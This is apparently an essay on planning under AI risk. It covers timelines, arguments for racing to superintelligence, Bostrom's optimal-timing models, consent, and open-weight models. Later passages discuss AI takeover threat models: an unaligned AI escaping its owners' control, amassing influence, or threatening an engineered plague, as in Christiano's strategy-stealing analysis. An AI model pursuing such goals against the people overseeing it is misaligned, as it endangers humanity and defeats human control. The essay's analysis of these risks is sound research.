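The arithmetic supports him when a plan needs several independent parts to work, because the plan's chance of success is then the product of their chances. Raising one part's chance from 20% to 30% makes the whole plan 1.5 times as likely to succeed, whether the other parts have a 90% chance or a 10% chance. People choosing which part to work on can therefore ignore the other parts' chances, but they need to consider them when comparing this plan with a different one, because a 1.5-fold increase in a tiny probability is still tiny.

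Some commenters remained doubtful. One expected that if 100 people played to their outs without shared leadership, many would work at cross-purposes. Another pointed out that one of a player's outs may be that the next few turns will go better than feared, in which case playing for the best expected result will usually beat a desperate gamble. Long timelines are one such out for someone who fears that AGI is close.

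A recent argument for a very slow project shows how to play to an out without ignoring failure. *Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* (2026) defends work on reprogenetics, the use of genetic technology in human reproduction, as a way to produce exceptionally intelligent people who might solve alignment. They would take at least 15 to 20 years to grow up. The essay supposes that AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year and would be fatal, and that the project brings humanity's rescue forward from year 50 to year 40. This saves humanity only if AGI would have arrived in that decade:

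$$0.95^{40} - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.129 - 0.077 = 0.052$$

With a 5% chance of AGI each year, the gain is about five percentage points. With a 10% chance, it is about one point. Both figures account for the large probability that AGI arrives before year 40 and the project comes too late. Conditioning on humanity reaching year 40 would raise the estimates to 40 and 65 points. The essay's estimate is weakest in assuming a ten-year acceleration, which few projects could achieve. Bringing the rescue forward from year 41 to year 40 would add only about 0.6 points at the 5% rate.

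### Weighting by impact

A planner can avoid both errors by weighting scenarios by impact instead of conditioning on it. The planner estimates how likely each scenario is, separately estimates how much the work would help in it, and multiplies the two. Scenarios where the work does little receive little weight, but an unlikely scenario does not seem more likely just because the work would be useful in it.

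A campaign for AI regulation has the most leverage when the public's appetite for regulation is moderate. If the appetite is too low, any law that passes will be too weak, and if it is very high, adequate laws will pass without the campaign. We can model the appetite as a number from 0 to 10 whose probability falls linearly to zero at 10. The chance of adequate laws then follows a logistic curve centered on 5, where each additional unit of appetite multiplies the odds of adequate laws by about 2.7.

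The campaign helps equally at an appetite of 3 and an appetite of 7, so a campaigner who looks only at leverage will prepare equally for both. But 3 is more than twice as likely as 7, so it deserves more than twice the preparation. Multiplying leverage by probability shifts the most important value from 5 to about 4.6. The appetite has only a 20% chance of falling between 4 and 6, but nearly half of the campaign's expected impact falls in that range. Someone who prepared only for that range would neglect the rest.

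Tracking the probability of success also helps when winning is not the only goal. Suppose a card player values winning at $100 and an hour of free time at $5. The player should concede a game that would take another hour once the chance of winning falls below 5%. A player who considers only the games that end in victory will never concede. Similarly, people who assume success can't tell when a plan's chance of success has become too low to make it worth pursuing.

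A commenter on Delaney's essay proposed putting this into a table, with a row for each kind of work, a column for each range of timelines and a rough estimate of leverage in each cell. The table would show which work helps across many timelines, which is especially useful to someone very unsure about timelines. To choose between the other rows, a planner would also need a probability for each column.

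### Estimating the leverage of short and long timelines

Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor tried to fill in some of those cells in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). They compared how much good people could do if AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, setting aside the probability of each scenario.

They distinguished two ways of doing good. Takeover impact comes from reducing the risk of AI takeover, and its value is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. Trajectory impact comes from making that future better, for example by preventing a coup carried out with AI. Its value is the improvement multiplied by the chance that no takeover happens, so weighting by survival is correct for this kind of work.

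People who favor short timelines usually point out that if timelines are short, fewer people will have worked on the problem and there will be more risk to remove. MacAskill and Taylor accept both points but add that longer timelines leave more time to gather resources. The effective altruism community, which supports much AI safety work, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, it would be roughly two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027. But governments and other funders would also have longer to act, so each additional person might matter less.

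They then estimated how good the future would be if humanity avoided a takeover. Each multiplied four probabilities: that nobody gains extreme power, that no other catastrophe occurs, that enough people with good values have influence, and that those people avoid later mistakes in working out and acting on their values. Taylor's result was 0.21 for 2027 and 0.27 for 2035, while MacAskill's was 0.044 and 0.068. Taylor's estimates are about four to five times MacAskill's, but both rate 2035 above 2027, Taylor by 29% and MacAskill by 54%. Forethought summarizes this as a difference of 30% to 50%.

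The main disadvantage of 2027 is a greater risk that a few people seize extreme power, while for 2045 it is that authoritarian governments, especially China's, may have more influence. MacAskill gives 2035 a rating 58% higher than 2045, and Taylor gives it one 93% higher. Taylor's listed probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not the 0.14 used in the calculation. Correcting this would reduce the 93% to about 75% but leave the ranking the same.

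By these estimates, someone who could reduce the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would need to reduce it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do equal good. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately would reduce the risk by at least this much more in the 2027 scenario, and should therefore focus on short timelines.

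Funders probably don't meet this condition, because they would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully by 2027. New organizations take time to build, and new researchers take time to train. Longer timelines may also bring a slower transition, during which funders could buy large amounts of safety research from AI systems that people still control. Forethought therefore advises funders to focus on AI arriving closer to 2035. It tentatively advises people working on trajectory impact to focus on later dates, such as 2045, because a takeover is less likely if AI arrives later.

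MacAskill and Taylor avoid the error when they ask how good the future would be without a takeover. That value is what a successful effort would save, and they multiply it by the reduction in risk. In the earlier example, if the long-timelines future were worth 50% more, the second project's value would rise from 0.004 to 0.006, which is still only half the value of the first.

The appendix's wording could mislead readers, though. In its advice on when people should "condition on 2027 timelines", "condition on" means "concentrate on". The probabilities still matter, as Forethought notes elsewhere. If someone thought 2035 was three times as likely as 2027, work aimed at 2027 would have to reduce risk by about four to five times as much as work aimed at 2035 to be equally valuable.

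The value estimates are also fragile. MacAskill and Taylor say they could easily have ranked short timelines first with a slightly different model, or if they had done the same exercise on another day. They consider the method more important than the numbers. That seems right, because several of the probabilities are what they call "illegible guesses".

### Planning with broad timelines

The probabilities are hardly more certain. Ord (2026), in *Broad Timelines*, argues that nobody can predict the arrival of transformative AI well enough to plan around a single date, or to choose between "short" and "long" timelines. He recommends using a broad probability distribution over dates. In an interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he gives a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from about three to more than 100 years away.

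With a distribution this wide, slow projects can be worth doing even if we don't assume that humanity survives. In Ord's example, the risk that AI comes too soon cuts the expected value of a five-year project by a fifth, or even by half. If the project would otherwise have ten times the impact of a quicker one, it is still five to eight times as good, even counting the futures in which it comes too late. A tenfold advantage is hard to achieve, but even with a 50% loss, the slow project is better if it would otherwise have more than twice the impact.

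Ord thinks people sometimes reject such projects because they imagine how foolish they would feel if AI made years of work obsolete. He says that feeling like a "chump" does not show that the decision was wrong. He also argues that uncertainty does not allow anyone, including people who prefer later dates, to pick the timeline that suits them, and that governments should prepare for early AI even if it is less likely.

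Someone can accept all this and still think that most people should work on short timelines. They might put a 25% chance on full automation of AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five, and consider those chances high enough to matter. They might also think that work aimed at the near future has more leverage, because they can predict which companies and methods will be involved. Ord agrees that work on short timelines is more concrete and more neglected, and that it addresses the period when society is least prepared.

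Much depends on whether work for one timeline remains useful in another. In the earlier example, suppose the short-timelines project also added 0.005 to the chance of survival if timelines turned out to be long. Its value would rise from 0.012 to 0.014. Delaney argues that switching from short-term to long-term plans is easier than the reverse, because people will have time to adjust if AI is slow to arrive. But building a community takes many years, and nobody can rush it at the end. Forethought likewise notes that people can't always postpone long-term work without losing something.

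Delaney finds the reasons to focus on short timelines somewhat stronger overall and suggests focusing on roughly the 30th percentile of one's forecast, but calls this very simplistic. Delaney also recognizes that a single percentile can't suit everyone. Employees of AI companies should focus more on very short timelines and high-school students on longer ones, even if their forecasts are identical, because they can do different things at different times. Ord would have the whole field specialize this way, so that somebody prepares for each plausible period and people with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years don't abandon it because AI might come first.

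## Racing and acceleration: benefits counted only if AI stays under control

People often give governments and companies two arguments for building advanced AI quickly. One is that whoever builds it first will shape the future, so the right country or company must build it before its rivals do. The other is that AI will save lives, so each day of delay means more deaths. Both arguments rely on benefits that people will receive only if the AI obeys its builders. In this section, "success" means that the AI obeys its builders and humanity survives.

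### The case for building it first

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens by saying that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. It argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits", so the United States and its allies must win, as America won the space race. David Sacks, the administration's adviser on AI, said that AI could alter the balance of power in the world, so "the United States must win the AI race", according to the law firm Katten's summary, *White House Reveals AI Action Plan*.

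The argument has three steps:

1. The country that leads in AI will use it to gain wealth and military power and to set the rules for everyone else.
2. It is much better for the United States and its allies to have that power than for a rival to have it.
3. So the United States should build AI faster than its rivals.

The words "will use it" in step 1 contain the assumption that AI will obey its builders. This was mostly reasonable for the AI systems of 2025, because they were too weak to take power from anyone. It is much less certain for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Step 3 also depends on the assumption that hurrying won't make the AI harder to control.

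Companies have used the same reasoning about each other. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) recounts how DeepMind's founders set out to build superintelligence for the benefit of humanity. OpenAI's founders had a similar aim but distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI distrusted OpenAI. Each group thought the technology would be safer in its own hands, and each added another competitor to the race.

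Some people in the race do discuss failure. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants independent testers to check powerful models for the risk of losing control of them, and the government to be able to block a release that fails. He adds in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, that stricter rules may be necessary if AI becomes a threat to humanity. According to Quartz, his January essay *The Adolescence of Technology* argued that the prize is so great that nobody in the race can be trusted to slow down. Someone who believes this can accept that racing is dangerous and still race, because they expect their rivals to continue regardless.

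### What if the rival would stop too?

Suppose a country that races has a 0.6 chance of success, and success is worth 100. If it holds back, half the time a rival builds AI first, with the same 0.6 chance of success, but the rival's success is worth only 50 to the country. Otherwise the rival also holds back, and the two sides agree to a pause. AI built after the pause has a 0.9 chance of success, and success is again worth 100.

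Racing is worth 0.6 × 100 = 60. Holding back is also worth 0.5 × 0.6 × 50 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 100 = 15 + 45 = 60. But the comparison changes if we count only the cases that end well. Success after racing is always worth 100. Holding back succeeds 75% of the time, so its average value given success is 60 / 0.75 = 80. Racing now appears 25% better because its more frequent failures no longer count.

If $m$ is the chance that the rival matches the country's restraint, holding back is worth $30 + 60m$. The country should race if $m$ is below one half and hold back if it is above.

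| Chance that the rival also holds back | Holding back, full value | Holding back, given success |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 50 |
| 25% | 45 | 67 |
| 50% | 60 | 80 |
| 75% | 75 | 91 |
| 100% | 90 | 100 |

Whatever the rival does, racing is worth 60 when all outcomes are counted and 100 when only successful ones are. A government that counts only success will therefore never see holding back as better than racing, even when the rival is certain to pause. It has no reason to find out whether its rival would agree to stop, although nothing matters more in this example.

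The country might be right to race. If nobody will match its restraint, racing is worth 60 and holding back 30, and both figures include the chance of failure. Holding back is better only if $m$ exceeds a break-even point, which depends on how much a rival's success would be worth to the country. The break-even point would be two thirds if that success were worth nothing and one sixth if it were worth 90.

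The example also assumes a country that races will win. If it has only an even chance of finishing first, and the rival's success is again worth 50, racing is worth 45 instead of 60. The country should then hold back if the rival is more than 25% likely to do the same. These figures all value failure at 0. A lower value would also favor holding back if there is any chance of a joint pause.

### The Manhattan Trap

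In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the usual reasons for racing to build superintelligence are also reasons to expect a race to end badly. They were responding to proposals for an American program modeled on the Manhattan Project. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended such a program for AGI.

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, the two assumptions that they think the case for such a race needs. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The other is that states are rational, understand what superintelligence would mean and care most about their own survival.

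Racing for a decisive advantage raises the risk of war. Such an advantage would have to overcome nuclear deterrence, so China or Russia would see an American project nearing completion as an existential threat. Either might attack data centers or chip factories while it still could, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons to try to keep the war limited.

Katzke and Futerman say the United States could avoid this danger in three ways, none of which helps the case for racing. Its rivals might not realize how important superintelligence is, but then they wouldn't be racing. The United States might keep its progress secret, but a project this large would be hard to hide. Or its rivals might hold off because they expected to win, but that would require a race so close that nobody had time to spare for safety.

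They also argue that the race would make loss of control both worse and more likely. AI that could defeat a superpower's military would be a mortal danger to its builders if it stopped obeying them. A decisive advantage probably requires AI to improve very suddenly, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress or intervene to stop it. Sudden progress leaves little time to develop new methods of control, and a race encourages states to move resources from safety to speed.

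Finally, a state could keep control of the AI and still lose the liberal democracy that advocates of racing often say they want to defend. The company, officials or project leader in charge of the system would have the same decisive advantage over the rest of their own country, which would make a coup much easier. The winning project would also have to work quickly and in secret, with little democratic oversight.

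A country has to avoid all three dangers to benefit from winning. Katzke and Futerman don't put probabilities on them, but a country with an 80% chance of avoiding each, given that it had avoided the ones before it, would have only about a 51% chance of avoiding all three. Step 1 of the race argument treats that chance as 100%.

They conclude that the two sides face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. They illustrate it with a game in which each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, the racer gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table reverses the usual order of this last pair, but the text makes the meaning clear.) With these payoffs, holding back is better if the other side has more than a one in nine chance (about 11%) of holding back.

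The earlier example is also a trust dilemma. Holding back is worth 90 if the rival pauses and 30 if it doesn't, while racing is worth 60 either way, so holding back is better only if the rival is more than 50% likely to pause. Given success, holding back is worth 100 if the rival pauses and 50 if it doesn't, while racing is worth 100 either way. Conditioning on success therefore removes the reason to cooperate, because racing is never the worse choice.

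### Replies to the Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a case in which a rational state would race despite the danger. The United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, an outcome it considers as bad as losing control, so it accepts the 10% risk. This argument for racing counts the risk of failure, and its conclusion follows from its numbers. If racing also carried a 15% chance of a ruinous war, the total risk would be 23.5% and the United States should hold back. It should also hold back if an agreement cut the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10%.

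The numbers also depend on how bad the rival's victory would be. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity with the first atomic test. A state that cares mainly about its own survival may rank foreign domination and human extinction as equally bad. People who agree with Compton would consider a 10% risk of extinction far too high to accept in order to avoid a 20% risk of foreign domination.

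Holding back can also fail, and Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists many ways a pause might do harm. Development could move to less careful countries or into secret military programs. Signatories might cheat, or go to war over accusations of cheating. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, leading to explosive progress when it ended. Enforcement might require a dangerously powerful state, and a temporary pause might become permanent. Bostrom was not replying to Katzke and Futerman, but their case for cooperation has to hold up given these possibilities.

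In the earlier example, suppose one third of apparent pauses conceal a secret program that lets the rival build AI first. A pause would then be worth 70 on average instead of 90, so the country should hold back only if its rival were at least 75% likely to agree to pause.

How often a rival could cheat depends on inspection. Katzke and Futerman think even far from perfect inspection could work, because neither side wants to race if it trusts the other. They expect a superintelligence project to need enormous data centers that satellites can see, and to be easy to distinguish from most civilian AI. They admit that more efficient algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would make inspection harder. It seems doubtful that inspectors could tell the projects apart, since commercial companies such as those Häggström describes are trying to build superintelligence. A treaty would need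 to specify which of these companies' training runs were forbidden, and satellites can't show what a data center is being used to train.

Cooperation also requires each side to believe that the other understands the danger. An American official who thinks China's leaders dismiss the risk of losing control of AI will expect them to race, and may therefore race too. Häggström answers the common "but China" objection by pointing out that Chinese leaders are unlikely to be more eager than American ones to destroy the world. This is surely right about what they want, but leaders who don't want to destroy the world may still underestimate the risk of doing so.

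Another reply is that many people who talk about a race don't mean a race to superintelligence. The Action Plan's opening is largely about markets and technical standards, and the White House also wants to turn America's lead in chips, data centers and models into "an enduring global alliance". Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can seek a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence. But this weaker aim justifies less risk. If a rival's lead would mean lost markets instead of conquest, the rival's success might be worth 90 to the country in the example, and the country should hold back if there is more than a one-in-six chance that its rival will hold back too.

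A leader might also use its advantage to make its system safer, by stopping to test it while competitors catch up. Bostrom considers this one of the more attractive kinds of pause, because it needs no treaty and ends by itself. He adds that it is unclear who is ahead, and that any lead is only a few months. Katzke and Futerman would say that a longer lead gives rivals more reason to attack.

### The cost of delay

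Some people want AI soon regardless of who builds it. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of 2023, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that slowing AI down would cost lives, and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". But AI prevents those deaths only if it works as intended, an assumption he left unstated there. He had stated it a few months earlier in *Why AI Will Save the World*, where he described AI as something people own and control, like any other technology. This makes his argument consistent, but a reader who doubts that people will control superintelligence has no reason to accept its conclusion.

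About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of success, and success would end all of these deaths at once. A one-year delay that didn't improve those odds would lead to about 50 million expected deaths. The figure would be 62 million only if success were certain, because AI would provide no cures if it failed. If failure would kill all eight billion people, a one-year delay would save more lives than it lost if it raised the chance of success by more than about 0.6 percentage points. A delay that cut the risk of failure from 20% to 15% would save hundreds of millions of lives.

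Amodei applies the argument about the harms of delay to medicine instead of to AI itself. He expects AI to produce so many new drugs that regulators will struggle to keep up, and notes that approval typically takes seven to eight years. He would speed up approvals while letting the government block AI models that fail safety tests. Faster drug trials can harm patients, but they don't require anyone to release a more powerful AI, so his argument depends much less on the assumption that AI stays under control.

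### Bostrom's calculation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom became well known for warning about AI in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In his 2026 paper, he takes the chance of failure into account and still argues for moving fairly quickly. He says building superintelligence is less like playing Russian roulette than like having risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill you.

In his simplest model, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. With successful superintelligence, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies immediately. Let $x$ be the probability of failure. Launching superintelligence now gives people more expected years than never launching it if:

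$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40$$

This holds as long as $x$ is below about 97%. If success would raise life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would fall to 33%. If life after success were also twice as good, the limit would be 67%.

Bostrom doesn't condition on success here. Someone who did would compare 1,400 years of life with 40 and recommend launching at any risk below 100%. Bostrom's limit on acceptable risk is so high because the 1,400 years that could be gained are 35 times the 40 that could be lost.

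The 97% limit applies only to a choice between launching now and never launching. Bostrom's next model also lets people wait while researchers make AI safer. The risk falls by a fixed fraction each year, while people die at a rate of one in 40 a year. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its current level each year, launching immediately gives an average of 700 more years of life. His formula puts the best time to launch about nine years later, when the risk has fallen to 32% and the average is about 774 years. Launching immediately is therefore a mistake if waiting is possible, even though a 50% risk is well below the 97% limit.

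An early launch can be the better choice when progress on safety is slow, because waiting achieves little, or when it is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small. In his more detailed models, Bostrom assumes that researchers learn most about safety just after they have a working AGI to study. The best strategy in these models is often to reach that stage quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

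The short waits depend partly on the assumed death rate of one in 40, or 2.5%, a year. At 170,000 deaths a day, only about 0.8% of humanity dies each year. The model spreads deaths evenly over time, but most people alive today will die decades from now, so it counts about three times as many deaths in the first year of waiting as will actually occur. With a constant rate of 0.8%, the same formula gives a wait of about 28 years, until the risk is 12%. That is too long, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age. The best delay in this example is probably between nine and 28 years, which weakens the model's case for haste.

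### Leaving out future generations

Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting perspective. In his model, the loss from extinction is therefore only the remaining years of eight billion people. He says this plainly and leaves an analysis that includes future generations for later work. So his model includes the probability of failure but counts only part of the loss that many people would see in it.

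Including the rest can change the answer enormously. Häggström recounts Bostrom's estimate that $10^{16}$ people could live on Earth in the future. If each of those lives counted as much as one lost today, reducing the risk of extinction by even one part in 160 million would justify a year's delay that led to 62 million deaths. Häggström is wary of such calculations, which multiply tiny probabilities by huge numbers, and he thinks the danger to people alive now is reason enough to worry about AI.

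A less extreme approach is to maximize humanity's chance of survival. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the risk of launching superintelligence against the risk that something else destroys humanity first. The best time to launch is when another year of safety work would raise humanity's overall chance of survival by only as much as another year of exposure to other threats would lower it. Suppose those threats carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, and the risk from AI again starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its level each year. Humanity should then wait about 64 years, until the risk from AI is about 2%. With the same forecast of progress on safety, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of nine years and a 32% risk from AI.

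Binder was still surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity as a whole. The model also implies that selfish people who want to survive should accept more risk than that, so giving them better safety techniques might not always make the world safer.

In discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom defended his approach as ordinary academic philosophy, which works out what follows from a view one may not fully hold. His earlier papers had done the same for a perspective that includes future generations. One critic replied that the new paper often drops the "if" and asserts that surgery is the appropriate comparison. The critic has a point, because readers may remember the comparison but forget that it considers only people now alive.

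Commenters also disagreed about what people want. One thought most people care far more about their living relatives than about distant descendants, and cited falling birth rates and a survey in which participants did not find extinction uniquely bad. Another replied that almost any politician would be horrified by a world in which everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily, so governments clearly care whether humanity continues. People can care less about future generations than about themselves and still consider extinction much worse than it is in Bostrom's model.

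The model has an odd consequence even for those who care only about the living. Bostrom notes that the probability of doom could instead stand for the expected share of people who die. The model therefore treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97% of people, with 1,400 years of life for the rest. One reader argued that hardly anyone would accept the second, and that the first is worse because it might leave nobody to continue humanity. Bostrom answered that he meant the simple model to show only when life expectancy rises, not that such a risk is acceptable. He also writes in the paper that his analysis does not support any particular policy.

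Readers have drawn policy conclusions from it anyway. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) reports that Beff Jezos, a prominent advocate of accelerating AI, praised Bostrom for endorsing acceleration. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström fears that policymakers will read it the same way, and he accuses Bostrom of writing a case for haste that he can disown whenever someone objects.

### Who may take the gamble

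A gamble can have a good expected value and still be wrong to impose on other people. Häggström's 2025 paper begins with a taxi driver whose route crosses a bridge that has started to lift. Jumping the gap would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks his passengers, who refuse. Häggström compares this with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, deciding whether to release a new model. The model's benefits are much greater than five minutes saved, but the risk falls on eight billion people whom Altman has not asked, and nobody knows the probability of disaster.

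Knowing the probability wouldn't settle how much risk is acceptable. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed that each person name a "Faust parameter", the highest chance of extinction they would accept in exchange for advanced AI, and gave his own as 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a number to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. A limit on risk has to cover all companies' models together.

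Häggström criticizes Bostrom for never mentioning consent. The omission matters for the comparison with surgery because whoever launches superintelligence chooses for everyone, not just for themselves as a surgical patient does. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström suggests that collective consent from a solid majority of the world's population is a reasonable requirement for superintelligence. He doesn't require consent from each person, as doctors do before operating, because nobody could ever build a large engineering project if every affected person could refuse it.

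A decision to wait also affects people who haven't agreed to it. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the very poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so their interests may favor an earlier launch. A healthy 25-year-old who votes for a 30-year pause is asking an 80-year-old to give up any chance of benefiting. Majority consent gives both of them a say but doesn't remove the conflict between them.

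Companies can use the race argument to get around the need for consent by saying that if they stop, someone else will build the AI anyway. Häggström accepts that this helps explain their behavior but denies that it excuses it, since a company that always reasons this way helps create the race it complains about. The less a company's restraint would change, the stronger the excuse, so it is weakest when competitors are waiting to see whether the company will stop. Häggström thinks regulation will probably be necessary, first in the United States and then by international agreement. He cites polls suggesting that most people in the West want to slow the race down, but says that legitimate consent would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed about it, and he saw neither condition met in 2025.

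## Open models: benefits that depend on AI being controllable

One way to stop a few companies from deciding the future for everyone is to release open-weight models, which anyone can download. Supporters argue that nobody could then use AI to dominate others, because everyone would have it. In this section, success means that people keep control of the AI they use and humanity survives.

The argument has three premises:

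1. Many different people and organizations will have capable AI.
2. Each owner's AI will do what its owner wants.
3. People who defend themselves with AI will be able to match those who attack with it.

Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, has defended the last two openly. He told the journalist Billy Perrigo that people set an AI's goals and would be stupid to give it a drive to dominate. If someone's AI behaved badly anyway, by accident or design, he said it would be "my good AI against your bad AI". He told The Hub that good people are more numerous and better funded, so their AI will be more powerful.

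The second premise depends on somebody having solved the alignment problem. A downloaded AI may still pursue goals of its own, in which case its owner can't rely on it for protection. LeCun's good AI can defeat the bad AI only if most owners have a good one.

Suppose ten organizations each have a powerful AI, and each AI has a 10% chance of a flaw that turns it against its owner. If the flaws are independent, the chance that most of the ten are flawed is only about one in 7,000, but the chance that at least one is flawed is 65%. Spreading AI therefore makes people much safer if a single rogue AI can't do lasting harm, and much less safe if it can. If all ten organizations run copies of the same open model, either all the copies are flawed or none are, so the chance that nobody has a good AI is 10%, the same as with only one owner.

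The fear of concentrated power can still justify some risk. Suppose a future in which many people control powerful AI is worth 100, and one in which a single company controls it is worth 60. Given success, openness is better by 40. If keeping the model closed gives an 80% chance of success, that option is worth 48, so releasing the model is better only if the chance of success stays above 48%. Someone who values control by one company at 90 should require a chance above 72%.

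### OpenAI and its first critics

On December 11, 2015, OpenAI's founders announced that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and broadly and evenly distributed. The version of the announcement now on OpenAI's website (OpenAI, 2015) has "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", but a copy published that day in Conn (2015), *OpenAI Announced*, has "as is possible safely". The website version lacks "safely", the only word in that sentence that made distribution depend on safety.

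Sam Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that he expected OpenAI's AI to surpass human intelligence and that everyone would be able to use it. Levy asked whether this would empower a "Dr. Evil". Altman replied that many AIs would probably stop the occasional bad actor, just as good people, who are the majority, together contain the bad ones.

Six days after the announcement, Scott Alexander replied on his blog, Slate Star Codex, with *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He pointed out that discussing who would use AI presupposes "that you can use an AI". He thought that if even Dr. Evil could control the first superintelligence, humanity would have done far better than it could reasonably expect.

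Alexander proposed thinking instead about Dr. Good, who tests his AI until he is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral is faster because he skips the tests, so Dr. Good's main hope is that the best researchers will join his team and give him a lead. If Dr. Good publishes his work before he has finished testing, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch it on, so the most careless person with enough computing power decides when everyone faces the risk.

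Alexander accepted that openness would make sense if AI improved slowly and people could control it easily. He doubted both conditions, and he thought concentrated power was a much smaller danger than extinction. Governments can break up monopolies, for example, and people can copy software almost for free. This part of his case is weaker because it relies on governments remaining stronger than the companies they regulate.

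Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, answered that the first human-level AI would require large-scale computing. That requirement would keep it away from a careless hobbyist, but not from a careless company or government. The requirement also offers less protection once someone publishes a trained model, since running a model takes far less computing power than training it.

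### Which kinds of openness lower the chance of success

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) separates the control problem, his name for the alignment problem, from the political problem of ensuring that the people who control AI use it for the common good. Wide distribution is meant to solve the political problem, but it can make the control problem harder.

Bostrom also distinguished between the things a developer can share:

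| What developers share | Bostrom's judgment | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety techniques | Good, if they reveal little else | More people can improve and use them |
| Goals, values and governance | Generally good | Rivals who trust each other have less reason to cut corners |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed | Society can prepare, but competitors may race harder |
| Science and source code | Good in the near term, dangerous when advanced AI is close | More competitors reach the end at about the same time |

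If everyone has the same code and research, competitors differ mainly in computing power and data, and the leader's advantage shrinks. Suppose a control method takes six months to build and test after the rest of the AI is finished. A developer with a one-year lead can wait and still be ahead, but one with a one-month lead would lose to a less careful rival. A close race also rules out safety methods that weaken the AI, such as one that makes it run a hundred times slower. So openness about code and science can lower the chance of success even if nobody deliberately misuses what developers share.

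Outsiders can also make AI safer. Bostrom thought developers could fool themselves about an AI's safety more easily than about its abilities, because they get less objective feedback about safety. Outside researchers might correct this bias and care more about the public good. He considered his conclusions tentative, but thought that losing the option to slow down was an important drawback of openness.

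Bostrom rejected the idea that many AIs would keep each other in check. Competition among modern humans did little to help the other human species alive at the time. AIs built from the same published code might share a flaw. Attack may also be easier than defense. If a destructive microorganism is cheap to make and very expensive to stop, each additional person who can make one adds to the danger, however many good people there are.

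Openness might not even prevent a monopoly. If computing power is plentiful and only one insight is missing, any small group that finds it could build superintelligence on its own once everything else is published.

In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) discussed an early version of Bostrom's paper and suggested dividing up source code as well. Developers could publish the code that defines an AI's objective but not the code that pursues it, so that the public could check the objective without being able to build the AI.

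Another compromise is to share research now and stop when advanced AI is near. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's first research director, proposed this in an early email quoted by Willison (2024). He warned that if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with enough hardware. Bostrom saw that this plan avoids much of the danger but gives up a main reason for openness, because a developer who can stop sharing hasn't committed to sharing the benefits of advanced AI.

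### When a majority can copy the winning strategy

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives a more precise version of the argument in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He asks whether humans could keep most of their influence over the future while competing with some unaligned AI, rather than whether to publish models.

Suppose unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the rest. The humans could form 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the AI, then by symmetry each should end up with an equal share, leaving humans with 99% of the influence. This works only if, for any strategy the AI could use to gain long-term influence, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that works about as well. Christiano calls this the strategy-stealing assumption, and he credits the overall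 argument to Jessica Taylor.

Christiano lists eleven ways this could fail. The first, which he thinks is the most important, is that alignment fails. If every smart AI wanted to fill the universe with paperclips, building one would help only people who wanted paperclips. The 99 human groups would have the resources to build AI but no way to make it work for them. If they built it anyway, they too would be handing their resources to unaligned AI.

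Several of his other exceptions affect the third premise, that defenders can match attackers. An AI that doesn't need a living planet could threaten to release an engineered plague, a threat humans can't safely copy. An AI with 1% of the resources might also devote all of them to gaining influence while humans devote only a tenth of theirs, which could give the AI nearly 10% of the influence.

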